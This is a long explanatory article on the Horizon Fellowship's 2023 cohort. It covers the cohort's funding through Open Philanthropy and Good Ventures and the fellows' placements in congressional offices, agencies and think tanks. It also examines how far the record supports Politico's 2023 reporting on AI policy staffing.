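# The 2023 Horizon Fellows: Their Placements in Congress, Federal Agencies and Think Tanks, and the Politico Investigation

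## What is the Horizon Fellowship, and who paid for the 2023 cohort?

The Horizon Fellowship pays people who know about artificial intelligence, biotechnology and other emerging technologies to work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks in Washington, DC. The political scientist Remco Zwetsloot launched the nonprofit that runs the programme, the Horizon Institute for Public Service (Horizon), in 2022. The first cohort had 15 fellows and the second, which started in 2023, had 20, according to a Horizon announcement reproduced in a forum post, *Want to work on US emerging tech policy?* The second cohort arrived as Congress was starting to work on AI legislation. In October 2023 the news outlet Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with ties to AI companies, was funding AI staff in the offices that would write that legislation.

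### Why government offices take staff on someone else's payroll

A congressional office or agency that takes a fellow gets a full-time member of staff whose salary somebody else pays. Other programmes used this arrangement before Horizon. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) runs a fellowship that sends scientists to Congress and the agencies, and a smaller organisation, TechCongress, sends technologists to Capitol Hill. Open Philanthropy reported in 2021 that TechCongress had received seven placement offers for each fellow it selected in 2020, and that 100 offices had shown interest in the 30 congressional fellows AAAS had in 2019. Some of that demand is surely for free labour as much as for expertise, but the figures don't show how much.

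The usual explanation for the shortage is low pay and slow hiring. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a page that recommends Horizon to donors, says that less than 1% of AI PhD graduates enter government, and describes federal hiring as slow, hard to navigate and much worse paid than industry. Founders Pledge has a reason to make the gap look wide, because it is asking for donations to close it. But politicians have made the same complaint about themselves. The politicians it quotes include Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, who said Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" with AI.

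### From a foundation's trial project to a separate nonprofit

Zwetsloot came to the idea through hiring. In an interview for The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he recalled recruiting staff in 2019 for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Many people who understood the technology well had no policy experience, which made them risky to hire. It was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. He tried to advise the technical people he couldn't hire, but found very few programmes to send them to.

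Zwetsloot already knew Open Philanthropy a little because it was the main funder of CSET, and the foundation agreed to support a fellowship on a trial basis. He had never run a nonprofit and had not registered a charity, so Open Philanthropy housed the project, though he says he ran it independently.

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Good Ventures has no staff, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. For most of its history, Open Philanthropy largely advised Tuna and Moskovitz on where their money should go. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

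Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and part of it prioritizes catastrophic risks from AI. The Chronicle of Philanthropy has reported that Open Philanthropy has funded both AI safety and the movement itself. In its calls for fellows, the foundation did not mention effective altruism, but it asked for people with an interest in, or expertise relevant to, the "long-term societal impacts" of AI and biosecurity (protection against dangerous pathogens). Many in the movement share that concern.

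Applications for the first round closed on 15 September 2021. All 15 finalists found a host and started their placements in 2022 as part of what was then called the Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship. According to the list Open Philanthropy published with the grant, ten went to think tanks and similar nonprofits, three to federal agencies and two to the Senate.

Horizon took shape while that cohort was at work, and gradually took over the fellowship from Open Philanthropy. The call for placements starting in 2023, *Technology Policy Fellowship*, appeared on Open Philanthropy's website and did not mention Horizon. Renewing a placement also required Open Philanthropy's agreement. But Horizon's 2022 tax return, as copied on Civic Intelligence's database page *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, describes the fellowship as Horizon's flagship programme and lists screening applications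 as its work that year. People could therefore apply to Open Philanthropy in 2022 and start work in 2023 as Horizon fellows, which helps explain why outsiders had trouble telling the two organisations apart.

### How the fellowship worked in 2023

Applicants sent a CV of up to two pages, short answers about their motives and experience, and an essay of up to 500 words. Think tank applicants also sent a writing sample. Outside advisers helped read the applications. Most placements required several years of professional experience and some demonstrated expertise in AI, biosecurity or a related field. Junior fellows, who could go only to think tanks, needed a recent degree and a demonstrated interest. Open Philanthropy expected most fellows to have no policy experience and designed the rest of the programme accordingly.

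By the final stages each applicant had to settle on one track. The terms that Open Philanthropy set for 2023 differed from track to track:

| Track | Training | Time to find a host | First term | Maximum | Base pay per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congress | 3 weeks, full-time | 3 weeks | 12 months | 24 months | $105,000 |
| Executive branch | 10 weeks, part-time | 2 months | 12 months | 24 months | $105,000 |
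| Think tank | 10 weeks, part-time | 2 months | 12 months | 24 months | $105,000 |
| Think tank, junior fellow | 10 weeks, part-time | 2 months | 6 months | 12 months | $70,000 |

The ten-week course ran from January to March and took seven to ten hours a week, mostly online, so that fellows could keep a job or finish a degree. It began with a remote weekend and ended with one in Washington. Fellows learned how the institutions work and who the main actors are, practised writing for policymakers, and heard from guest speakers with long experience in government. Congressional fellows instead moved to Washington in January or June and trained full-time with a partner organisation, which the call did not identify. They were paid from the first day of training because they had already had to give up other work.

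To find a placement, each fellow then drew up a shortlist of hosts. The programme's staff introduced fellows to the hiring managers, commented on their writing samples and coached them for interviews. Hosts decided whom to accept, and the programme did not assign fellows to offices. A finalist whom no host accepted within the time limit had to leave the programme, though this never happened in the first two cohorts. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that somebody had once compared the service to a dating app. He thought there was more to it than that, but accepted the basic picture of people with mutual interests who weren't finding each other.

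Once placed, fellows worked full-time for their host offices. Horizon offered them mentoring and career advice, and the cohort met regularly, sometimes with senior policy figures. According to Zwetsloot, the fellow and the host decided what the fellow worked on. Fellows could also switch between a think tank and a placement in Congress or an agency after the first year, so a list of the 2023 cohort's initial placements may not show where every fellow finished.

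On top of base pay, fellows received $15,000 a year towards health care, up to $3,000 a year for professional development, and $3,000 for moving to Washington if they needed it. Zwetsloot described the salary as a compromise that had to be high enough that money was no reason to turn the fellowship down, but low enough to deter people who would never accept a government salary afterwards. For the 2027 cohort, base pay is $78,000 for junior fellows, $130,000 for fellows and at least $190,000 for a new grade of senior fellow, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career*.

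### Where the money came from

Open Philanthropy's published grant for the fellowship, $2,869,940, paid for the 2022 cohort, not the 2023 one. The total includes Open Philanthropy's grants to individual fellows and some of their hosts, along with the other costs of running the programme, and averages about $191,000 for each of the 15 fellows. Horizon's accounts are consistent with this, since the new nonprofit spent only $222,005 in 2022 and made no grants.

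The 2023 cohort was funded differently. Good Ventures gave Horizon $11,837,990 for "general support". The gift is listed in Good Ventures Foundation's tax return for July 2022 to June 2023, *Return of Private Foundation or Section 4947(a)(1) Trust Treated as Private Foundation*. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a compilation of such filings, dates the gift to 2023, presumably because the foundation's accounting year ended that year.

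Horizon's own Form 990, the return US charities file every year, indicates that Good Ventures paid earlier, in the second half of 2022. The copy at Civic Intelligence shows income of $11,937,990 for calendar 2022 and $11.8 million in the bank on 31 December. Subtracting the $100,000 that Grantable lists from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund leaves $11,837,990, exactly the amount of the Good Ventures gift.

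The public copy of Horizon's return omits donors' names, so this match is based on arithmetic, but a second figure supports it. To show how broad their support is, charities must report how much any one large private donor gave beyond 2% of the total. Horizon reported $11,599,230, exactly what a single gift of $11,837,990 would produce. So on 1 January 2023, with training for the new cohort about to begin, practically all the money Horizon had came from Good Ventures and the Open Philanthropy Action Fund.

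Horizon took in $4,351,283 in 2023 and spent $4,214,849, so it ended the year with slightly more in reserve. Cause IQ's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, another summary of the tax filings, divides the income into $3,930,916 of contributions, $418,903 of investment income (much of it probably earned on the unspent launch grant) and a little under $1,500 from other sources. Because Good Ventures had attached no restrictions to the launch grant, the 2023 cohort could equally be described as paid for by new donors or by the launch grant, which the new donors then replenished.

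It is also unclear who most of the new donors were. The Chronicle of Philanthropy noted that Horizon named the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation among its other supporters in 2023. Grantable's list names the donors of $140,000 in 2023 gifts, less than 4% of the year's contributions. Of that, $125,000 came from the Guardian of Angels Foundation, $10,000 from the Amado Foundation and $5,000 from a Morgan Stanley charitable trust. The list includes no gift under the Lonsdale name. The remainder may have come from people with no link to Open Philanthropy, or some of it may have come from the same donors through another channel.

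Grantable also lists a 2022 grant of $6,451,344 from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, but the other two gifts already account for all of Horizon's 2022 income, and the listed amount is more than all donors gave in 2023. The listing may be wrong, or the two organisations may have recorded the money differently. The filings don't resolve the discrepancy.

The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that Horizon spent $2.66 million in its "first year as an independent nonprofit", a figure that matches neither calendar year in the returns. The most likely explanation is that it covers twelve months beginning in 2022 and ending in 2023, but the magazine gave no dates. The figure includes all of Horizon's spending, including staff, workshops and career advice, so it is not a budget for the 2023 cohort.

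The returns don't break spending down by cohort either. Some of the 2023 money went through other organisations. Cause IQ lists fellowship grants of $543,982 to the Federation of American Scientists and $240,000 to TechCongress. Open Philanthropy said in its first call that some fellows would be paid through a think tank or partner organisation, and these grants may have served that purpose. It is unknown which fellows the grants supported, and the year's total could include 2022 fellows who stayed on for a second term.

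Based on the published pay, twenty fellows at the full rate, with the health-care allowance, would cost roughly $2.4 million for a year, or somewhat less if some were junior fellows. The launch grant was nearly five times that amount, so Horizon could have promised the whole cohort its pay before any other donor contributed.

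## Who were the 2023 fellows, and where did they work?

Horizon announced on 22 August 2023 that its new fellows were starting work that summer in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. The post, which the Daily Caller News Foundation later reproduced, did not name them. Public biographies confirm one of the 20 fellows, Jack Titus. Two other people were certainly Horizon fellows but may have joined a later cohort. It is unclear who funded a fourth person, Joel Burke.

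| Fellow | Field | Track | Host | Horizon fellow? | Cohort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack Titus | AI | Think tank | Federation of American Scientists | Yes | 2023 |
| Thomas Woodside | AI | Think tank (junior) | Center for Security and Emerging Technology | Yes | 2023 or later |
| Matthew Burtell | Not stated | Think tank (junior) | Center for Security and Emerging Technology | Yes | 2023 or later |
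| Joel Burke | AI | Congress | Senator Mike Rounds | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

Horizon publishes profiles of its fellows on its website, under "Meet our Fellows" and "Fellow Accomplishments", so having only one confirmed name out of 20 is not a sign of secrecy. These four names come from biographies on other organisations' websites, most of which don't say which cohort the fellow was in.

Titus was an AI policy fellow at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a science policy nonprofit, and his biography there lists him in Horizon's second cohort. Woodside and Burtell both worked at CSET, the Georgetown think tank. Woodside is called a "Horizon Junior Fellow" in another FAS biography, and Burtell has the same title on the website of Lawfare, a national security law publication. Neither is among the 15 people Open Philanthropy listed for 2022, so they must have joined in 2023 or later.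 Their work at CSET doesn't show which cohort they joined, because CSET had already taken a junior fellow, Krystal Jackson, from the 2022 cohort.

Burke was an AI fellow for Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, according to the Federation of American Scientists. He isn't on the 2022 list either. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* placed a Horizon AI fellow in Rounds's office. Burke may well have been that fellow, but his job title isn't enough to confirm it, because Rounds's office also had an AAAS fellow that year and neither his biography nor a later one from Research!America (2026), a group that campaigns for medical research, names his funder.

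Horizon's 2023 grants to TechCongress and FAS make such cases harder to resolve. At the standard pay and health allowance, the TechCongress grant would cover exactly two fellows for a year and the FAS grant about four and a half. FAS may therefore have been paying people who worked elsewhere as well as its own fellows. Someone Horizon paid through another organisation could easily leave Horizon out of a short biography.

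### Which offices took somebody new

Politico listed offices rather than people, but comparing its list with the 2022 placements shows roughly where the 2023 cohort went. Only two cohorts existed when the article appeared, since applications for the third had closed just a month earlier. If an office had a Horizon fellow in October 2023 and no one from the 2022 cohort had started there, the fellow was probably from the 2023 cohort.

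| Host | Field | 2022 fellow who started there | Likely cohort of the fellow Politico described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senator Richard Blumenthal | AI | None | 2023 |
| Senator Mike Rounds | AI | None | Probably 2023 |
| Senator Todd Young | Biosecurity | None | Probably 2023 |
| House Science Committee | AI | None | Probably 2023 |
| RAND Corporation (think tank) | AI | None | Probably 2023 |
| Senator Martin Heinrich | AI | Max Katz | Probably 2022 |
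| Senate Commerce Committee | AI | Julia Pan | Probably 2022 |
| CSET | AI | Krystal Jackson | Unclear |

The main reason for caution is that fellows could change hosts for their second year, so someone who started at the Brookings Institution in 2022 could have been working for Rounds by autumn 2023. But the fellow in Blumenthal's office almost certainly belonged to the 2023 cohort. That fellow, whom Politico did not name, came to Congress straight from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. A 2022 fellow who changed hosts would have come from a think tank or an agency, and none of the 15 biographies from that year includes a job at OpenAI.

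The fellows in two of the offices more likely came from the older cohort. Katz, a computational astrophysicist who had worked for the chipmaker NVIDIA, joined Heinrich's office in the summer of 2022, and the fellowship's rules allowed him to stay for up to two years. The Senate Commerce Committee had hired its fellow permanently by October 2023. An aide said the fellow had worked mostly on the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that funds semiconductor manufacturing and research. This fits Pan, who joined the committee's space and science subcommittee in 2022, much better than someone who had just arrived.

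By this count, the 2023 cohort sent about four people to Congress, compared with two from the 2022 cohort. There may have been others, because Politico focused on the offices with the most influence over AI legislation. Of the four senators with a Horizon fellow that October, two were Democrats and two were Republicans. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, written in late 2025, counts nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones across all cohorts, a split that critics of a Democratic donor might not expect.

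The four fellows in Congress, Titus, Woodside, Burtell and at least one fellow at RAND account for about eight placements, several of them only probable. The placements of the remaining dozen are uncertain. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported in November 2023 that most Horizon fellows had backgrounds in AI or biotechnology and that just one focused on space. The 2022 cohort had ten AI fellows and five biosecurity fellows, so the space specialist may have been new. The specialist could also have been Pan, whose title was AI fellow but who worked for a subcommittee on space.

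### Defense, Homeland Security and State

No available evidence confirms a 2023 placement at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security or State. Politico reported that "current and former" Horizon AI fellows were working at all three, but these may have included 2022 fellows, who had already joined two of the departments. Jess Rogers, a lawyer who specialises in nonproliferation, went to the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy. Lisa Einstein went to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which is part of Homeland Security.

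Einstein, an AI fellow, matches Politico's description. Rogers was a biosecurity fellow, so either Politico used "AI fellow" loosely or another fellow also worked at the Defense Department. A Horizon advert that Binghamton University reposted in July 2026 lists DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, as a past host. None of the 2022 fellows started there, so the DARPA fellow could have come from the 2023 cohort or from one of the later cohorts Horizon had placed by then.

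The State Department is the most likely of the three to have taken a 2023 fellow, because none of the 2022 fellows started there. The advert and Founders Pledge both list it among the departments where Horizon has placed fellows, but neither gives a year. Horizon also lists it as a place where its alumni have found permanent jobs, so a 2022 fellow who finished in the summer of 2023 and then joined the department would fit Politico's wording equally well.

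### What the fellows worked on

Titus has the fullest public record. He had been a high-school teacher in Austin, where he taught an introductory philosophy course, and he finished a master's degree in economics at the University of Texas in May 2023. His FAS page lists six publications, the first dated 12 July 2023.

Much of the early work was practical. The first item set out six ideas for the national AI strategy. A running list of AI proposals in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets defence policy, followed a week later, and a similar guide to AI provisions in the House and Senate spending bills followed in November. Congressional staff can use these trackers to see what other committees are proposing without reading every bill. In October FAS published recommendations on AI in health, education and labour, where the effects of current systems matter more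 than any future catastrophe.

Two later pieces dealt with severe risks. The first, from March 2024, was about preparedness frameworks, which are AI companies' plans for testing their models for dangerous abilities and responding to any they find. It compared AI to climate change, arguing that the harm to society would probably build up from many different systems, so one company's promise about its own models was a poor remedy. The second, from August 2024, was a public comment on the US AI Safety Institute's draft guidance on preventing the misuse of powerful general-purpose models. It welcomed the draft as a significant step towards reducing catastrophic risks.

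These publications span more than thirteen months. A full fellow's first term lasted twelve months, so Titus may have stayed for part of a second, although a public comment can appear after its author has left. Their subjects matter to the later argument over whether Horizon fellows pushed Washington towards distant dangers. Titus wrote about catastrophic risk and argued for stronger measures than companies' own promises, but at least as much of the work was about ordinary legislation and present uses of AI.

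Woodside, who had already co-written two published papers on machine learning, worked at CSET on closing the gap between technical and policy discussions of AI. Burtell's biography gives only the title and host organization.

Burke, if he was the Horizon fellow, is the best-documented example from Congress. He supported Rounds's office on AI, technology and security. Before that, he had worked mostly in business. He had led business development for e-Residency, the Estonian government's digital identity scheme for foreigners, worked with a start-up in Cameroon, and been a partner at Tribe AI, which helps companies adopt AI. Neither biography mentions a particular bill, so his influence on legislation can't be judged from them. Work in a senator's office is rarely credited by name, so it is much harder to trace than a think tank report.

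There is no named example of a 2023 fellow in the executive branch. The closest is a data scientist whom the Washington Examiner, citing a Horizon profile, describes as working at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls. This fellow studied whether those controls could reduce risks where AI and biology meet. Another profile describes a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee who supported work on export controls. The Examiner doesn't give either fellow's cohort. No 2022 fellow started at either office, but both fellows could have joined in 2024.

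Zwetsloot's examples are also hard to date. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that fellows had worked on auditing AI tools for equity, on technology infrastructure in Africa and on biotechnology research in Russia. He spoke at most length about fellows helping to run the Department of Health and Human Services' programme of free home COVID tests and masks. That was almost certainly the 2022 cohort's work, since he gave it as a highlight of the first year and Katarina Watney had joined the department's emergency response office in 2022.

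### What they did next

Burke was still working on AI policy in 2026. According to Research!America, he leads the AI portfolio for a senior senator on the Armed Services Committee, aiming to help the armed forces use AI and speed up American science. Rounds sits on that committee, so Burke may have stayed in the same office, but Research!America doesn't name the senator. Titus has left FAS, which lists him as a former fellow but doesn't give his next job. The biographies of Woodside and Burtell describe them as current fellows, so they don't cover what happened afterwards. Both fellows in the Examiner's export control examples received offers to continue in government.

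Horizon's retention figures cover all its cohorts together. Founders Pledge reported that every fellow who had completed the programme had stayed in policy or public service, and that more than 50 fellows had been placed. The first two cohorts had only 35 members in total, so that count must include at least one later cohort, whose members may not have finished. The 100% retention figure probably covers the 2022 fellows and any 2023 fellows who had completed their terms.

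Horizon later gave a lower figure. In an advert copied by the job board Rise, it said that more than 90% of alumni had moved into full-time policy or government roles, and it gave the same figure in the July 2026 advert. Presumably at least a few alumni had gone elsewhere by then or had not yet found a full-time post.

Most of the 2023 cohort has probably stayed in policy work, but Horizon's overall rate of more than 90% does not establish that the 2023 rate was also above 90%. If the alumni were just the 35 people in the first two cohorts, no more than three could have left the field. Even if all three were from 2023, 17 of that year's 20 fellows would have stayed. With 60 alumni, up to five could have left, and the minimum for 2023 would drop to 15.

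"Policy and government" is also broad enough that a junior fellow who moved from one think tank to another would count as a success, although no government office would have gained staff. And Horizon chooses people who already want public careers, so one would expect a high rate even if the fellowship changed nobody's plans. Founders Pledge's interviews with several current and former fellows are more direct evidence of an effect. All of them felt that Horizon had meaningfully influenced their decision to enter public service, and all planned to continue. Founders Pledge still thought it too early to judge the effect on careers with confidence.

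## What did Politico report in late 2023, and does the record support it?

Politico published Brendan Bordelon's article on 13 October 2023, less than two months after Horizon announced that its new fellows were starting work. He wrote that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks, and that they were already involved in negotiations over AI legislation. He also linked them to a wider network that wanted Washington to focus on the long-term dangers of AI. Critics feared that this focus would draw Congress away from harms AI was already causing, such as biased decisions and misinformation, and benefit the leading AI companies.

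Bordelon was right about nearly all the placements that anyone can check, and largely right about the money. He had much less evidence that the fellows were writing AI law or had changed what Congress worried about.

### Why these offices mattered

Three of the senators on Politico's list, Heinrich, Rounds and Young, were working on AI with Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader. In the autumn of 2023 the four ran the AI Insight Forums, nine meetings where senators heard from outside experts. Fortune (2023) counted 165 guests between September and December, including technology executives, academics and venture capitalists. The September meeting, which brought together the heads of the biggest technology companies, was closed to journalists and the public.

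The forums led to a policy roadmap in May 2024. According to DRG News (2024), a South Dakota news site, it summarised what the senators had learned and listed topics for committees to take up. Turning any of this into law was therefore up to committees such as House Science and Senate Commerce, which were also on Politico's list. Heinrich and Rounds also chaired the Senate's AI caucus, according to the *Artificial Intelligence Caucus* page from Senator Martin Heinrich's office.

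Blumenthal was outside Schumer's group but closer to an actual proposal. He chaired the Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, according to his office's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. He and the Republican senator Josh Hawley had proposed a framework that included requiring companies to hold a government licence to develop the most advanced AI systems. Critics told Politico that only large companies could cope with such a rule. So the article's most sensitive placement was the fellow in Blumenthal's office, who had come straight from OpenAI.

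### Were the fellows where Politico said they were?

When Politico asked about their Horizon fellows' work, four of the six congressional offices described it, confirming that each had, or had recently had, a fellow.

| Office | Likely cohort | Reply to Politico |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Martin Heinrich | 2022 (Max Katz) | The senator decides policy, and the fellow always works under senior aides and legislative staff |
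| Senator Mike Rounds | 2023 | No reply to several requests |
| Senator Todd Young | 2023 | The biosecurity fellow has limited involvement in AI policy and is busier with Young's work on a biotechnology commission |
| Senator Richard Blumenthal | 2023 | Would not say whether the fellow works on licensing; the senator makes his own decisions |
| House Science Committee | 2023 | The fellow works on the committee's AI priorities under the direction of policy staff |
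| Senate Commerce Committee | 2022 (Julia Pan) | The fellow worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, and the committee has since hired the fellow |

Politico identified the other two through its own reporting. It found the Blumenthal fellow's biography on Horizon's website and identified a fellow from Rounds's office in photographs of the September forum. Politico named neither person, so the names in the table come from Open Philanthropy's published list of its 2022 fellows. A newer fellow could in principle have replaced Katz by October 2023.

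Politico was less careful about timing. It wrote that "current and former" fellows with salaries funded by Open Philanthropy were working at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State and for the two committees. But former fellows no longer receive a fellow's salary. By October the Commerce Committee was paying its former fellow itself, and some of the departments may have been doing the same.

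Politico named eleven hosts: the six offices in the table, the three departments, RAND and CSET. Five of them (Rounds, Young, Blumenthal, House Science and RAND) probably had fellows from the 2023 cohort. Heinrich, Senate Commerce and Homeland Security, where Lisa Einstein started in 2022, more likely had fellows from the 2022 cohort. The cohort is unknown for Defense, State and CSET. The article therefore covers two cohorts, and fewer than half of the hosts it lists can be linked to the 2023 fellows with any confidence.

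The headline's claim that the network was taking over Washington is hard to reconcile with the numbers. Horizon's first two cohorts had 35 members in total, many of them at think tanks. Bordelon (2023) reported in a December follow-up, *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants*, that AAAS had placed more than 270 scientists and engineers in Congress and the agencies that year. Horizon was unusual in how many of its few congressional fellows worked in the offices leading on AI.

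### Was Open Philanthropy paying them?

Open Philanthropy clearly funded the 2022 cohort, since it published the grant. Politico had less evidence about funding for the newer fellows. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, would not say how much it had spent on fellows since then, saying the number was still "in flux". Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked what share of Horizon's current funding came from Open Philanthropy.

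The tax filings mostly support Politico's account, since nearly all the money Horizon had at the start of 2023 came from Good Ventures. But Horizon itself funded the 2023 fellows, from general funds to which other donors also contributed that year. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy the following month that Open Philanthropy's launch grants had given Horizon "some runway", and that it now had to raise money more widely.

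Politico also called Horizon a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy "effectively created". That seems fair given how much the foundation did to get the fellowship started, though Zwetsloot would presumably describe it differently.

### Did the fellows write AI legislation?

Politico wrote that the congressional fellows seemed to have "direct roles in writing AI bills". Its evidence was a web page and some photographs.

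On the web page, Open Philanthropy told prospective fellows that work in Congress would include drafting legislation and educating members about technology. This job description, written before anybody had started, makes it likely that some fellows did such work, but it doesn't show that any particular fellow worked on an AI bill.

The photographs showed at least two Horizon AI fellows inside the September forum, one from Heinrich's office and one from Rounds's. Both senators helped to run the forums, so their AI staff would be expected to attend. The photographs can't show whether a fellow had drafted the senator's questions or was there to take notes. If the fellow from Heinrich's office was Katz, at most one of the two belonged to the 2023 cohort.

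The fellows could also be confused with one another, because by late 2023 Heinrich's and Rounds's offices each had two outside-funded AI fellows from different programmes. On 5 September, the law firm Akin Gump reported in *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors* (2023) that each senator had taken on an AI fellow from AAAS. Bordelon later dated those placements to October, after the first forum.

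The offices' replies are better evidence than the photographs. House Science came closest to confirming the claim, since its fellow was working on the committee's AI priorities. The committee listed these as innovation, American competitiveness and developing the technology in a transparent, trustworthy and fair way, so they did not focus on preventing an AI apocalypse. Heinrich's office stressed supervision, but its fellow could still have done a good deal of drafting, because junior staff in Congress normally draft under supervision.

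Two replies suggest that the fellows concerned did little work on AI rules. Young's fellow was a biosecurity specialist who, according to his office, had little to do with AI. The Commerce Committee's fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act. Politico noted that the act has several provisions on AI research, but it became law in 2022, before the push for AI rules that the article covered.

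In the remaining case, Blumenthal's office refused to answer. That isn't evidence that the fellow worked on licensing, but the office didn't rule it out, as it easily could have if the fellow had been kept away from the subject. So the least is known about the case that mattered most to Politico's argument. The article did not identify any bill, or part of one, that a Horizon fellow had written.

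### Did they push Congress towards catastrophic risk?

The best-documented lobbying in the article came from RAND's own staff. On 19 April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND scientist, emailed a detailed licensing proposal to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations established by the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. Alstott said he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email and explained that the document was not yet final. Its chief executive, Jason Matheny, separately recommended licensing to the House Science Committee.

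Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million for work on AI risk that same month, and another $10 million for biosecurity in May. RAND denied that the money affected its recommendations. Even so, Politico had good evidence that senior people at an organisation funded by Open Philanthropy were promoting licensing to Congress.

Politico had no comparable evidence about the Horizon fellows. The article treats RAND's leadership, CSET's researchers and the fellows as parts of one network, so readers could easily think that Alstott's email showed what a fellow in a Senate office was doing. Some senators were receptive to the message, including Mitt Romney, who said that testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". But Romney heard the testimony at a public hearing, and Politico does not list his office among the Horizon hosts.

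A Google document found by Politico does connect the fellowship itself to these concerns. It said that the programme would consider candidates who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in global catastrophic risks. The foundation had last updated it in August 2022, which suggests that it was meant for people applying to join the 2023 cohort. The document also said that the programme valued ideological diversity and did not expect applicants to hold any particular worldview. It therefore doesn't prove that applicants were tested on their beliefs, though it probably encouraged people with those interests to apply.

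Horizon had fellows with three of the roadmap's four authors, so the roadmap is a natural place to look for signs that the fellows moved catastrophic risk to the top of the agenda. *South Dakota Stakeholders Respond to Rounds' AI Roadmap*, from Senator Mike Rounds's office, promoted the roadmap with reference to health care, journalism, education, agriculture and finance. This suggests that it covered a good deal besides catastrophe, but doesn't rule out influence elsewhere in the document, because an office writing for voters at home would naturally choose such topics.

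### How others retold the story

The online news show TYT (2023) covered the article the same day, largely by reading from it. Other outlets made stronger claims. Politico had reported that the fellows had close ties to a network pushing Washington to focus on long-term risks. The Daily Caller News Foundation wrote that the fellows themselves were working in government "to shift policy focus" to existential risk, and added that the foundation behind them was "left-wing".

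Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico she was worried that licensing would entrench the biggest companies. The New American, a conservative magazine, turned this into a claim about motive, reporting that Raji contended Open Philanthropy wanted licensing *because* it would entrench them. Her remarks concerned the effects of licensing and don't establish why anybody supported it.

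In *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, published in Fortune's AI newsletter, Lazzaro (2023) wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence" and that the fellows were directly influencing AI policy. Politico had not called the effort covert, though one of its sources said it was "all kind of hidden". The word doesn't suit the placements, because Horizon had announced on social media that its fellows were starting work, and Politico got some of its facts from biographies on Horizon's website. The charge of secrecy is fairer about the money, given the two questions that Levine and Zwetsloot left unanswered. Lazzaro also left out Horizon's name and all the offices' replies, so Fortune's readers did not learn that Young's fellow had little to do with AI.

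Naked Capitalism's *"Effective Altruism" Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) went furthest, accusing Open Philanthropy of laundering its money through Horizon. The finance blog complained that Politico had focused too much on who was connected to whom and too little on why. It argued that investors were stirring up panic to get small competitors banned, because anyone with enough computing power could easily copy AI. The blog attributed this theory to an unnamed "surveillance state insider" and offered no evidence that Moskovitz or the fellows had this aim. As for the laundering accusation, Open Philanthropy published its grant for the first cohort, naming every fellow, and Good Ventures listed its gift to Horizon in its tax return.

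The Washington Examiner also got a detail wrong in 2025, when it wrote that Horizon had received $2.9 million in seed funding from Open Philanthropy. That money paid for the 2022 cohort, and Horizon's launch grant was about four times as large.

Effective altruists who discussed the article online disagreed about how unfair it was. Several objected that Politico had quoted a critic asking what claims of catastrophe were based on, when people in the movement had written about that at length. Another commenter thought it was perfectly reasonable to raise the foundation's ties to AI companies, but suspected that Horizon would not look unusual beside other foundations and companies active on Capitol Hill. Someone else partly blamed the movement for writing about AI as if readers already accepted its premises.

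### Politico's December articles

Bordelon's December reporting gave some support to the idea that Horizon was not unusual. On 3 December he described six new AI fellows whom AAAS had placed in the Senate, including one with Heinrich and one with Rounds. This time AI companies did help to pay, with Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplying about 35% of the money. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who advised OpenAI, had suggested the programme to the head of AAAS over dinner in July, and then asked friends at the companies to contribute. AAAS said that the companies had no say in choosing or placing the fellows.

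In that article, Zwetsloot told Bordelon that Horizon had given AAAS $150,000 in "leftover general funds" to help start the programme, because Congress urgently needed people who understood AI. Anyone worried about Open Philanthropy's reach could point out that it now extended, through Horizon, to another organisation's fellows. But the same article makes the October story look less exceptional, since hundreds of people across the government held jobs that outside organisations paid for, some with money from companies that had a direct stake in the rules.

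Two more Politico articles that month were about RAND. *Think tank tied to tech billionaires played key roles in Biden's AI order* appeared on 15 December and covered the executive order on AI that President Biden signed in October. According to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023), the order included the kind of reporting requirements for AI companies that effective altruists favoured. A letter later published by the Senate Commerce Committee cited Politico's finding that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts. *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* followed on 26 December. RAND hosted Horizon fellows, but this dispute centred on RAND's own senior staff.

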